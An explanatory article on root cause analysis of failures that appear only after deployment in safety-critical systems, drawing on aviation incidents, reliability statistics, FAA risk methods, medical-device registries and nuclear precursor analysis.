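# Root cause analysis of failures that appear only after deployment in safety-critical systems

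## Why testing misses some failure modes

Root cause analysis traces a system's failure back to causes that can be changed to stop it from happening again. Engineers and accident investigators use it on safety-critical systems, which can kill or injure people if they fail. These include aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and, more recently, products that contain AI. Manufacturers test such systems at length before release, and regulators certify many of them against written rules. Some failures still appear only in service, months or decades later. The conditions that produce them may be very rare or slow to develop, or nobody may have thought to test them.

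On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a search site for US National Transportation Safety Board records. The drop lasted four to five seconds and probably came during a switchover between two flight computers, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident bureau, BEA. These elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) move control surfaces on the tail and wings. Normally one is in charge and the other stands by (AirlineGeeks, *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*).

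Airbus tested its candidate explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that follows solar activity, reports that only one held up: a high-energy particle had flipped a bit in the electronics, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. American and European regulators have long required protection against bit flips, and known remedies include storing critical data in three copies, according to a contributor to the engineers' mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. The aircraft had flown about 76,785 hours, but it was running the newest ELAC software, version L104. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), attributes the susceptibility to a software update. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that Airbus asked for changes on around 6,000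 aircraft. Airbus found that returning to the previous version removes the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*.

### Defect, trigger, failure, cause

A *failure* is when a system does not do what it should, in this case the nose dropping. A *failure mode* is the way it fails, here an uncommanded movement of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. One failure mode can have several causes. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, also pitched down by itself in 2008, after a unit that processes sensor readings sent wrong data.

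A *defect*, which many engineers call a "fault", is a flaw in design, manufacture, software or training that can cause a failure. It may stay hidden for years. A *trigger* is the condition that turns a hidden defect into a failure. On the A320, the defect is whatever makes a computer running L104 vulnerable to a corrupted bit, and the suspected trigger is a particle that corrupts the bit.

A *root cause* is a cause whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring. More than one cause can fit this definition, so where investigators stop looking is partly a choice. The high-energy particles that triggered the failure are a poor candidate because nobody can remove them. The software change in L104 is a better one, since the older version is safe. The step in design or testing that let L104 through is also a good candidate, because fixing only the software does nothing to prevent a similar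 fault in the next update.

Investigators also use the term *contributing factor* for a condition without which the failure would probably not have happened or would have been less severe. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026, still lists the A320's ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's investigation was still open when *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reviewed the case.

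### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose that every trial of a product fails with the same probability *p*, and that the trials are independent of one another. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the useful question is how large *p* could still be. By convention engineers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

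(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 1%. Lowering that bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials, again without a failure. The true probability may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show whether it is. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation if the failure rate stays constant.

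Some failure modes are so rare that only ordinary service provides enough operating hours to reveal them. If a failure occurs on average once in 10 million flight hours, the chance that it appears in a 5,000-hour test campaign is 0.05%. The campaign will almost certainly end without a failure, and engineers can then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3 in 5,000 hours, a bound 6,000 times higher than the true rate. In a fleet that flies 30 million hours a year, the same failure will occur about three times annually, with a 95% chance of at least one occurrence in the first year.

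Many defects in real software products cause failures so rarely that testing is unlikely to find them. E. N. Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence in 1984, using several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) tabulates his data. About a third of the defects each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running time, and another 28% about once in 1,580 years. The proportions were nearly the same for all nine products. A tester who runs one copy for a year has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering a given defect from the rarest group, but 5,000 customers running the product will together encounter it about once a year.

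Cobb and Mills concluded from the table that testers should imitate normal use to catch the most frequent failures first. The two rarest groups made up 61.6% of the defects but only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent groups made up 1.4% of the defects and 53.7% of those failures. This is good advice for raising the average time between failures, but weaker advice for an aircraft, where a failure's severity matters as well as its frequency, because imitating normal use will leave most of the rare defects in place.

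### Why more testing does not close the gap

Two 1993 papers concluded, using different arguments, that testing could never be extensive enough to demonstrate the failure rates that safety-critical software needs.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a type of requirement common in aviation, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing a single unit until it fails would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing ten units at once would take 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would still take 114. One observed failure is also far too few for a sound estimate, so the testing would have to run even longer.

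*Reliability growth models* don't remove the need for impractically long testing. They project how much software will improve as developers test and repair it. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend held, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those 23 bugs would alone take about 340,000 years.

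Another approach is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of the program and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, and each fails once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Physical parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies may well fail independently, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people make mistakes on the same difficult problems. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Even an experiment that found no shared failures would not prove independence. Butler and Finelli give the case of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and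 testers who therefore assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use Bayesian reasoning to work out how a rational observer should update a prior belief about a system's failure rate after a test without failures. If the observer has no prior knowledge and the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). This equals one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion more hours require a billion failure-free hours first. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must in effect have believed before the test that the system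 was that reliable.

That prior belief might rest on a developer's record or on mathematical proof. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, the expected chance of success in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes out of ten there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fail. A proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and reality can differ from that description. In the A320 case, a proof that the program text is correct would not cover a flipped bit unless the description included bit flips. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new defect of any severity, and that the only direct evidence against this is another long run without failure. The service record of one version therefore does not simply carry over to the next.

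The argument has limits. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves no time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that it will not be practical in every case. Extremely reliable complex products also exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from operating very many copies after release.

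The core of the 1993 argument therefore holds for fast, complex control software, and certification practice reflects it. The avionics standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors and relies on good development practice and documentation. British nuclear guidance set the assumed failure rate of safety software at no less than one in 10,000 demands, however good the software looks, so designers must add separate protection. Neither approach measures how often the software will fail.

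### Failure modes that longer tests would also miss

The 3/*n* rule applies when a test could have triggered the failure but ended too soon, as happens with failures that need *rare combinations of conditions*. On the A320, the failure apparently required a particle to strike the wrong bit, perhaps just as control was passing between two computers. Software is especially prone to such failures. Engineers can find a bridge's weak points by loading it beyond its normal stress, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually has no single stress to increase, only particular and non-obvious sequences of events that trigger failures.

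Testing misses failures caused by *ageing* because test units are new. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost part of its cabin roof after small fatigue cracks had grown and joined up over nearly 90,000 flights. Testing more new aircraft would add hours, but none of the aircraft would reach that age.

When engineers test parts separately, they miss failures caused by interactions between the parts. Littlewood and Strigini give a mechanical example, in which strengthening one member of a structure can shift strain to another member that the designers never meant to carry it.

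*Changed use* can make even a thorough test irrelevant. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes medical imaging systems that are trained on patients at a university hospital and make more errors when used on a very different population, such as military veterans.

The hardest failure modes to catch involve physics that was unknown when the rules were written, because the right test does not exist. In 2008, ice that had collected in the fuel system of British Airways flight 38, a Boeing 777, broke loose and restricted the fuel flow on the approach to London. The certification rules had not accounted for this hazard. Running more tests does not help with such a failure mode, because the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested.

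### Trained models and the software around them

Some products now contain a *trained model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the model's behaviour, so engineers can't compare an instruction with its requirement and correct the wrong line, as they can in written code. The National Academies note that the model's specification is the set of training examples itself. That specification always has gaps, and tests can share them. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so it would pass any test in which the bears stood in snow. The test set, a further collection of examples that developers keep back for checking, is always tiny compared with the range of possible inputs.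 A black-and-white picture of only 20 by 20 dots can take some 10¹²⁰ forms, while a test set may hold a few thousand or a few million examples. Developers have to assume that the model behaves sensibly between the examples they tried. Even a perfect score on 10,000 examples only bounds the error rate at 3 in 10,000, which would allow 30,000 failures a day in a service with 100 million daily requests. The bound also holds only if users' requests resemble the test set.

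Users reach a trained model only through *surrounding software*. In a driverless car, several models may interpret the camera and other sensor data, while other modules combine their outputs, locate the car on a map, plan a path and operate the controls. In a chatbot, code routes each request to a machine, adds the operator's standing instructions, turns the model's numerical output into text, and connects the model to memory and to tools such as web search. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers also place filters and classifiers around the model to screen inputs and outputs. It notes that safety assessments before release cover anticipated failure modes under controlled conditions, while deployed products also face deliberate attacks and uses their developers did not expect. Any part of the surrounding software can have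 an ordinary defect that testing the model alone will not find, and a wrong answer on the screen does not show whether the model or the surrounding code caused it.

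## Finding a new failure mode in fleet data

A failure mode missed in testing first appears as separate reports from people who don't know about one another. One mechanic finds a fuel stain under a wing, and a year later another mechanic finds one on a different aircraft. Someone has to notice that the two reports describe the same failure, and then work out how often it happens. That requires counting both the failures and the flights, hours or patients in which they could have occurred. Many industries lack a reliable count of the latter, which limits the methods their analysts can use.

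### Who reports what

US airlines and repair stations must file *service difficulty reports* on failures, malfunctions and defects. Manufacturers have a similar duty, and airlines also file a monthly summary of mechanical problems that only interrupted or cancelled a flight. Crews can report voluntarily, for example to NASA's reporting system. *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), an internal order of the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists 26 such sources. They include sales listings for used private aircraft, because sellers state how many hours the airframe has flown and the agency may have no better figure.

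Flight recorders add data from uneventful flights. Investigators can compare these with the flight that failed to find what was unusual about it, as they did with about 175,000 flights after the British Airways flight 38 accident. ASIAS, an American data-sharing programme, combines airlines' recorder data with crew reports and public databases, from 104 sources in all. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) notes that ASIAS has no worldwide operating data and that an FAA engineer may wait months for an answer to a request.

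Nuclear plants produce far fewer reports. Operators must send the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a *licensee event report* after certain shutdowns, equipment failures and breaches of operating limits. They sent 165 in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*), so NRC staff can look at every one.

The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million *adverse event reports* about medical devices a year. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The agency can't learn from these reports how many people have a device, but it can from a *patient registry*, in which hospitals record every operation of a given type, the model of the implant, and the patient's age and sex. If the implant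 is later replaced, the hospital adds that operation to the same record.

### From a report to a decision at the FAA

The FAA calls its procedure Monitor Safety/Analyze Data and uses it for every kind of aircraft. The current version is Order 8110.107B of October 2023, as amended by Change 1. The first eight of its 15 steps lead from raw reports to a documented cause.

Step 1 is to collect the data. In step 2, engineers look for a *hazard*, a condition that could cause or contribute to an accident. Under the 2012 version of the order, as the National Academies describe it, they first filtered events through a set of hazard criteria. Now a senior engineer, or preferably a group from several disciplines, goes through eight questions. Depending on the answers, the report may go elsewhere, for instance to security specialists if someone may have tampered with the aircraft's electronics. The reviewers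 also check whether the same design problem could affect other products, and whether an existing *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to aircraft owners, already deals with it. If the risk is negligible, the investigation stops, but the report stays in the database so that engineers can reopen it or count the event towards a trend.

If the hazard is urgent, step 3 allows the agency to issue an emergency directive before completing the analysis. Otherwise the engineer proceeds to step 4, a numerical risk analysis. If the result is above two-thirds of the agency's risk guideline, the case goes to step 5, a *corrective action review board*. Because this threshold is below the guideline, the board also reviews cases that would have exceeded the guideline under a slightly different assumption.

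Steps 6 to 8 concern the cause. Engineers may simply record an obvious cause with a clear remedy. They must carry out a structured causal analysis, usually with a diagram linking causes and effects, if any of these conditions holds:

- the hazard has a high profile, for example because people died;
- the board asks for the analysis;
- an earlier remedy did not work;
- several systems, or software, are involved;
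- the causes are unclear.

In practice the FAA expects the engineer to bring both the risk analysis and the causal analysis to the board, although the numbering suggests that the board meets before the cause is analysed. The board may meet several times on one case. Its members include at least three engineers besides the one presenting, along with people from flight testing and from the oversight of production and operations. Someone other than the person who calculated the risk must check the calculation beforehand. If the members can't agree, the branch manager decides. If the decision is to do nothing about a risk above the guideline, that manager must sign a memo accepting the risk.

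This procedure makes it harder for one engineer to dismiss a report without anyone noticing. The numbers can still be unreliable, and the first is often based on a handful of events.

### Putting a number on the risk

For airliners and business jets, FAA engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which they also applied after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. The main formula is

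fleet risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure leads to an accident × severity

A draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives an invented example. A capacitor in a passenger entertainment unit short-circuits and gives off smoke and sparks. The engineer searches the records, finds eight earlier short circuits on the same model, and learns from the manufacturer that the fleet has flown 8.64 million hours. Including the new failure, that is nine short circuits, or 1.04 per million flight hours. The fleet will average 335 aircraft flying 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, or about 8.5 million hours in total, so the engineer should expect about 8.8 more short circuits.

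One of the nine burned through its metal case. The engineer judges that 1 in 20 burn-throughs would start a fire the crew could not control, and that 9 in 10 such fires would end in a crash. The chance of a crash per short circuit is then 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10, or 0.5%. Based on past accidents, a crash of this kind kills 68% of those on board. The fleet risk is therefore 8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68, or about 0.03.

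The unit is a *weighted event*, which is an accident multiplied by the share of occupants it kills. The capacitor exceeds the guideline for aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, which is 0.02 weighted events over the remaining life of the fleet. The risk to one passenger is about 3.5 deaths per billion flight hours, far below the guideline of 100. A defect can therefore meet the guideline for individual risk while its expected harm across the fleet is still too high.

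The fleet risk of 0.03 is uncertain because nine events are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 4 to 17. That range alone puts the risk between 0.014 and 0.057, on both sides of the guideline. The judgement about fires matters even more. The handbook's text uses an assumed rate of one uncontrollable fire in 20 burn-throughs, but its worksheet uses one in four, which would raise the risk to 0.15. The National Academies note that the analysis can't settle the decision when the range of uncertainty overlaps the guideline, and they criticise TARAM for describing the uncertainty in its inputs inadequately. Under the current order, engineers should test how much the result depends on their assumptions when uncertainty is high. The calculation is still useful in the capacitor case because it identifies the assumption that most needs a laboratory test.

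### Does the failure become more likely with age?

The capacitor calculation assumes that an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Engineers check such an assumption by fitting a *Weibull distribution* to the ages at which units failed. It gives the fraction of units that will have failed by age *t*:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*)

The *characteristic life* *η* (eta) sets the time scale. At *t* = *η* the formula gives 1 − 1/e, so about 63% of units have failed, whatever the value of *β*. The *shape parameter* *β* (beta) describes how the risk changes with age. This is easier to see in the failure rate among the units that have survived so far:

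*h*(*t*) = (*β*/*η*)(*t*/*η*)^(*β*−1)

If *β* is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the failure rate falls with age. Engineers call failures that follow this pattern *early failures*, and they often come from manufacturing flaws that show up soon if they show up at all. If *β* equals 1, the rate doesn't depend on age and failures are *random*, like the capacitor's. If *β* is greater than 1, the rate rises with age, which engineers call *wear-out*. With *β* = 4, typical of fatigue in aluminium, a part's failure rate grows eightfold when its age doubles.

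The FAA handbook applies this to 53 ageing cargo aircraft, again invented. Ground staff notice fuel seeping from the wings of three of them, and each turns out to have a crack in the rear spar, one of the main beams of the wing. Three failures are too few to estimate both parameters. The engineer therefore takes *β* = 4 from general experience with aluminium and calculates only *η*, a shortcut known as *Weibayes*:

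*η* = (Σ*tᵢ*^*β* / *r*)^(1/*β*)

Here *r* is the number of failures, and the sum runs over every aircraft, including those that have not failed. Leaving out the survivors would make the part look much weaker than it is. But most of the fleet has not been inspected, so nobody knows which aircraft are survivors. The handbook solves this problem by defining failure as a crack large enough to cause an accident. No accident has happened, so every uninspected aircraft counts as a survivor at its present age. For each of the three cracked aircraft, the engineer adds the 5,000 flights that the crack would have needed to reach that size. The result is a characteristic life of 64,180 flights.

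The average aircraft in this fleet is 34.7 years old, has made about 30,400 flights, and will have made about 37,700 when it retires at 43. With these flight counts, the formula gives a 6.6% chance that an aircraft that has survived until now will develop an accident-sized crack before it retires, if nobody finds the crack first. That is about 3.5 such cracks across the 53 aircraft. The handbook's calculation, which uses each aircraft's own age, gives 3.2. If failures were random, the rate so far of three cracks in 1.6 million flights would give only 0.7 in the 390,000 flights still to come.

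The engineer estimates a 5% chance that a crack will not be found in time. The breakup of a wing would kill everyone on board, so the fleet risk is 3.2 × 0.05, or 0.16 weighted events, eight times the guideline. The handbook also recommends applying the same model to the fleet's past. It predicts about 0.13 accidents to date, which is consistent with the fleet's record of none. If it had predicted several, the engineer would have had to look for an assumption that was too high, most likely the 5%.

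Weibull analysis requires choosing the right measure of age. Metal fatigue in a wing usually depends on the number of flights, because each flight loads and unloads the structure, while other failures depend on operating hours or calendar years. If the right measure isn't clear from the physics, the FAA advises fitting the data in each candidate unit and keeping the one that best matches the observed failures.

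### When nobody knows how many devices are in use

An analyst with two million adverse event reports and no count of patients can't calculate a failure rate, but can look for a device with an unusual mix of complaints. The simplest tool for this is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which came from drug safety. Suppose that a database holds these reports on implanted heart devices:

| | Reports of sudden battery failure | All reports | Share |
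|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other devices | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio of the two shares is

(20/400) ÷ (100/20,000) = 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10

The share of reports that describe battery failure is ten times as high for device A as for its competitors. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 6 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Device A easily meets the widely used screening rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed for drugs in 2001, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared test statistic of at least 4.

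The calculation uses the number of complaints, 400, but not the number of patients, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that device A's battery fails ten times as often. If 100,000 people have the device, 20 reported failures amount to 0.02% of them. If 1,000 people have it, they amount to 2%, but the ratio is still 10. The ratio can also rise when the battery has not changed. If the manufacturer fixes a false alarm that accounted for 200 of the 400 reports, 20 of the next 200 reports would still concern the battery, and the ratio would be 20. A product with few other faults can therefore look worse on this measure than one that is bad in every respect.

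The ratio is best used to decide what to look at next. Analysts can calculate it with very little computation for every pair of device and problem in a database, then read the reports behind the highest values. To estimate a rate, they need the number of implants, from sales records or a registry.

### A hip implant that registries caught

The ASR, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, was a hip implant in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. Most other hip implants had a plastic or ceramic surface in the joint. DePuy began selling the ASR outside the United States in 2003. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared one version, the ASR XL, as substantially equivalent to older products, without requiring a clinical trial. Even a two-year trial might have missed the problem, because surgeons expect a hip implant to last well over ten years and many of the ASR's failures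 came after the second year.

In 2007, Australia's national joint registry identified DePuy's ASR hip implant as having more *revisions* (operations to replace some or all of the implant) than expected. DePuy withdrew it there in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000. According to the registry for England and Wales, about 12% of one version and 13% of the other were revised within five years. British guidance at the time called for no more than 10% in ten years.

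Registry data also helped show that the problem went beyond one brand. Alison Smith and colleagues, in *Failure Rates of Stemmed Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacements* (2012), analysed 402,051 first hip replacements in England and Wales, of which 31,171 were metal-on-metal with a stem in the thigh bone. Among younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for a 46 mm metal-on-metal joint and 1.6% for a 28 mm metal ball in a plastic cup. Larger metal-on-metal joints failed sooner than smaller ones, while larger ceramic joints did somewhat better than smaller ones. This pattern is hard to explain by poor surgical technique or unusually active patients, and points to the metal surfaces themselves.

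The registries could do this because they also recorded the hips that had not failed. But they counted a patient in pain as a success until the patient had another operation, and patients did not receive their implants at random, so analysts had to adjust for age, sex and health. The method is also slow, since a five-year revision rate takes five years to observe. In Australia, the registry signal came four years after the launch, but the worldwide recall took another three years, a delay that better statistics would not have shortened.

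### Learning from near misses

A nuclear regulator can't wait until there have been enough meltdowns to analyze statistically, so it has to learn from events in which some of the protections failed and the rest held. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time and the reactor was at low power, so no serious damage followed. Eighteen months later, a very similar sequence melted much of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

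The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after that accident. It was acting on a recommendation made the year before, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979. Analysts take each event as given and use a risk model of the plant to calculate how likely the remaining protections were to fail as well.

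The calculation depends on the type of event. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the other generator has a 1% chance of failing, and operators would then have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the *conditional core damage probability* is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, analysts calculate the *increase in core damage probability* over the time it was broken. For example, if a broken pump raises the yearly probability of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and stays broken for 30 days, the increase is 0.00009 × 30/365, or about 7 in a million.

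The NRC counts an event as a *precursor* if either measure reaches 1 in a million, so both of these invented events would qualify. It calls a precursor "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or higher. According to Hunter, the staff screened out 141 of the 165 reports from 2024 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors. The NRC's page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes a public database of all precursors since the programme began, searchable by year and other features.

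This method assigns a severity to events that harmed nobody, which neither a proportional reporting ratio nor a count of accidents can do. It also lets the regulator track the whole industry's risk from year to year with only a few dozen events. However, the probabilities are only as good as the plant models. If a model omits a way two systems can fail together, an event that came close to that failure will get a misleadingly low probability. A curious person reading the report may be more likely to notice an unfamiliar failure mode than the calculation is to reveal it.

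### How fleet data mislead

*Under-reporting* does harm mainly because the share of failures reported varies with the effort of filling in the form, the fear of blame and the amount of publicity. If every hospital reported one failure in ten, analysts could multiply by ten. But if staff report 5% of the failures of one device and 20% of the failures of another, the second will look four times worse when both are equally reliable. A change in reporting habits can also look like a change in safety. *Save the Data* (Darby, 2012) summarises testimony to Congress on this problem by the US Government Accountability Office. The recorded rate of errors by air traffic controllers near airports nearly doubled between 2008 and 2011. In the same years the FAA changed its reporting rules several times and stopped storing controllers' names with the reports, which it believed had encouraged people to come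 forward. The auditors could not tell how much of the rise was real.

Missing denominators are common even in a well-documented industry. The same auditors could not calculate what percentage of pilot schools the FAA had inspected each year because the agency kept no historical list of the schools. A denominator can also be wrong. If a defect affects only aircraft with a certain part, dividing by the whole fleet's hours understates the rate among those aircraft. The FAA therefore tells engineers to include only the aircraft subject to the risk.

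*Inconsistent coding* hides a failure mode by scattering reports of it across a database's standard categories. A broken wire may be recorded as "electrical fault", "no output", "intermittent signal" or "user error", depending on who fills in the form. Twelve reports then become four groups of three, none of which stands out. Darby describes two FAA systems that covered some of the same incidents, in which aircraft came too close together, but used different lists of contributing factors, so analysts struggled to compare or combine the data. Searching the free text of the reports helps, as does reading a sample from neighbouring categories.

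Several defects can also look like one, which can lead investigators to look for the wrong kind of cause. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pumps come from a bad batch. The bad pumps fail at a steady rate of 20% a year and the good ones at 1%. In the first year, about 2.7% of all the pumps fail. By the tenth year, only about 1.3% of the remaining pumps fail, because most of the bad ones have gone and not because any pump has become more reliable with age. An analyst who fits one Weibull curve to the whole set will find *β* below 1 and conclude that the pumps have early failures that they outgrow, perhaps because of careless installation.

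Sorting the failures by batch would reveal the mistake, if somebody recorded the batch numbers. The FAA order calls for separate analyses wherever groups within a fleet differ significantly in model, use or operating conditions. But each split leaves fewer failures per group, and an analyst who tries enough splits will find a group that looks bad by chance. The analyst therefore still needs to confirm a suspicious group by physically examining the failed parts or by checking new data that weren't used to identify it.

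## Isolating the cause in stages

Fleet data show which units fail and under what conditions. To find out why, engineers need *staged fault isolation*, a sequence of examinations and tests that each rule out part of the system. Investigators first secure the evidence and fix the timeline. They then list the candidate causes, rule out as many as they can from records and by inspection, and test for the rest, first in single parts and then in assemblies. Finally, they try to reproduce the whole failure and look for a second case. Inexpensive, harmless steps such as reading a recorder come before steps such as taking apart a pump, which destroys evidence of how it was assembled.

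The investigation of British Airways flight 38 went through all these stages. On 17 January 2008 the aircraft, a Boeing 777 with two Rolls-Royce Trent 800 engines, was approaching London Heathrow after a ten-and-a-half-hour flight from Beijing. At 720 feet the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, commanded more thrust, but the right engine's thrust fell, followed seven seconds later by the left's. The aircraft hit the grass 330 metres short of the runway. One passenger broke a leg, and nobody died. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) took two years to explain the accident. *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (Sleight and Carter, 2010) describes a largely intact aircraft with no earlier defect in its engines and no physical blockage remaining in its fuel system.

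### Securing the evidence and fixing the timeline

Some evidence lasts only hours. Ice melts, some computer memory loses its data without power, and firefighting foam gets into open tanks. At Heathrow, investigators took their first samples of fuel leaking from broken engine pipes within two hours, and eventually collected 66 fuel samples.

They still lost about 45 seconds of data on the fuel metering valves, which control how much fuel enters each engine. The aircraft carried a crash-protected flight data recorder, which the regulations require, and a "quick access recorder", which airlines use for maintenance and monitoring. Only the quick access recorder stored the valves' positions. It held data in battery-powered temporary memory for about 45 seconds before saving it, so the most recent data was lost when rescuers disconnected the battery to make the wreck safe. The saved record ends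 shortly after the left engine began to lose thrust. If the trouble had started a few seconds later, the saved record would have contained no valve data from it.

Investigators can't rule out a cause just because evidence of it is missing. Foam had contaminated the centre fuel tank so badly that nobody could measure how much water it had held during the flight. Investigators therefore had to keep water from that tank as a possible cause until a later test helped rule it out. The test showed that the small pump used to transfer the last fuel out of the centre tank would freeze up if the fuel contained more than 10% water. On the flight, the transfer had finished normally. Smaller amounts of water would have ended up in the main tanks, where investigators found no excess.

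The next stage is to put all the recorded events on one clock. A timeline rules out a candidate cause if it came after the failure, or if its effects should have appeared earlier than they did. In the wreck of flight 38, circuit breakers for two fuel valves had tripped, and some of the valves' wiring was severed. But the recorders showed the valves open until impact, so the crash caused the damage.

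The timeline also gave the history of the fuel:

| Phase of flight | Temperature in left main tank | Fuel flow per engine, pounds per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | −2 °C | up to 24,176 |
| Cruise on the main tanks | −22 °C, falling to −34 °C | about 7,000, never above 8,896 |
| Final approach, before the failure | −22 °C | up to 12,288 |
| After the loss of thrust | −22 °C | 5,000 to 6,000 |

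On the approach, the autothrottle commanded more power four times in quick succession. Both engines responded normally to the first three commands. On the fourth, the fuel flow to each engine began to rise and then dropped. Both metering valves opened fully, which should have let through more than 38,000 pounds of fuel an hour.

### Drawing a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. The branches meet at OR gates, where any one of the causes below is enough, or AND gates, where all of them must be present together. If the causes are independent and rare, engineers can add their probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate.

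A simple tree for flight 38 might start like this:

- **Less thrust than commanded**, if any of these is true:
  - the engine is damaged, for example by a bird or by ice in its core;
  - the control system calls for too little fuel, because of a software defect, an electronic fault or radio interference;
  - too little fuel arrives, because the tanks are empty, a valve closes, the pumps fail, the fuel turns waxy, air enters the pipes or something blocks them.

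Blocked tank inlets would belong under an AND gate, because all three inlets in a main tank would have to be blocked to cut off its fuel supply. Each of the tank's two boost pumps has its own inlet, and the engine can suck fuel through the third if both pumps fail.

The tree also has to account for the failure of both engines. If each engine independently lost thrust once in 100,000 hours, the chance of the second failing within seven seconds of the first would be about 1 in 50 million. A *common cause*, one that affects both engines, is much more likely. Investigators therefore look at what the engines shared, which on flight 38 included the fuel, the cold, the thrust commands and the design.

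Investigators close a branch of the tree only when they have evidence against it, and they leave it open if it merely seems unlikely. Writing the evidence against a branch beside it helps others challenge that evidence.

### Half-splitting, and why intermittent failures break it

If the candidates lie along a chain, the quickest search is usually *half-splitting*. Suppose one of 16 parts in a row is defective. An engineer measures the signal after the eighth part. If it is wrong there, the defect is in the first eight parts; otherwise it is in the last eight. Three more measurements, each halving the remaining candidates, identify the defective part. Checking the parts one at a time could take 15 tests. In general, half-splitting needs about log₂ *n* tests for *n* candidates, so 1,000 candidates need about ten. Software engineers, including those working on AI products, use the same method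 to find which of many code changes introduced a bug.

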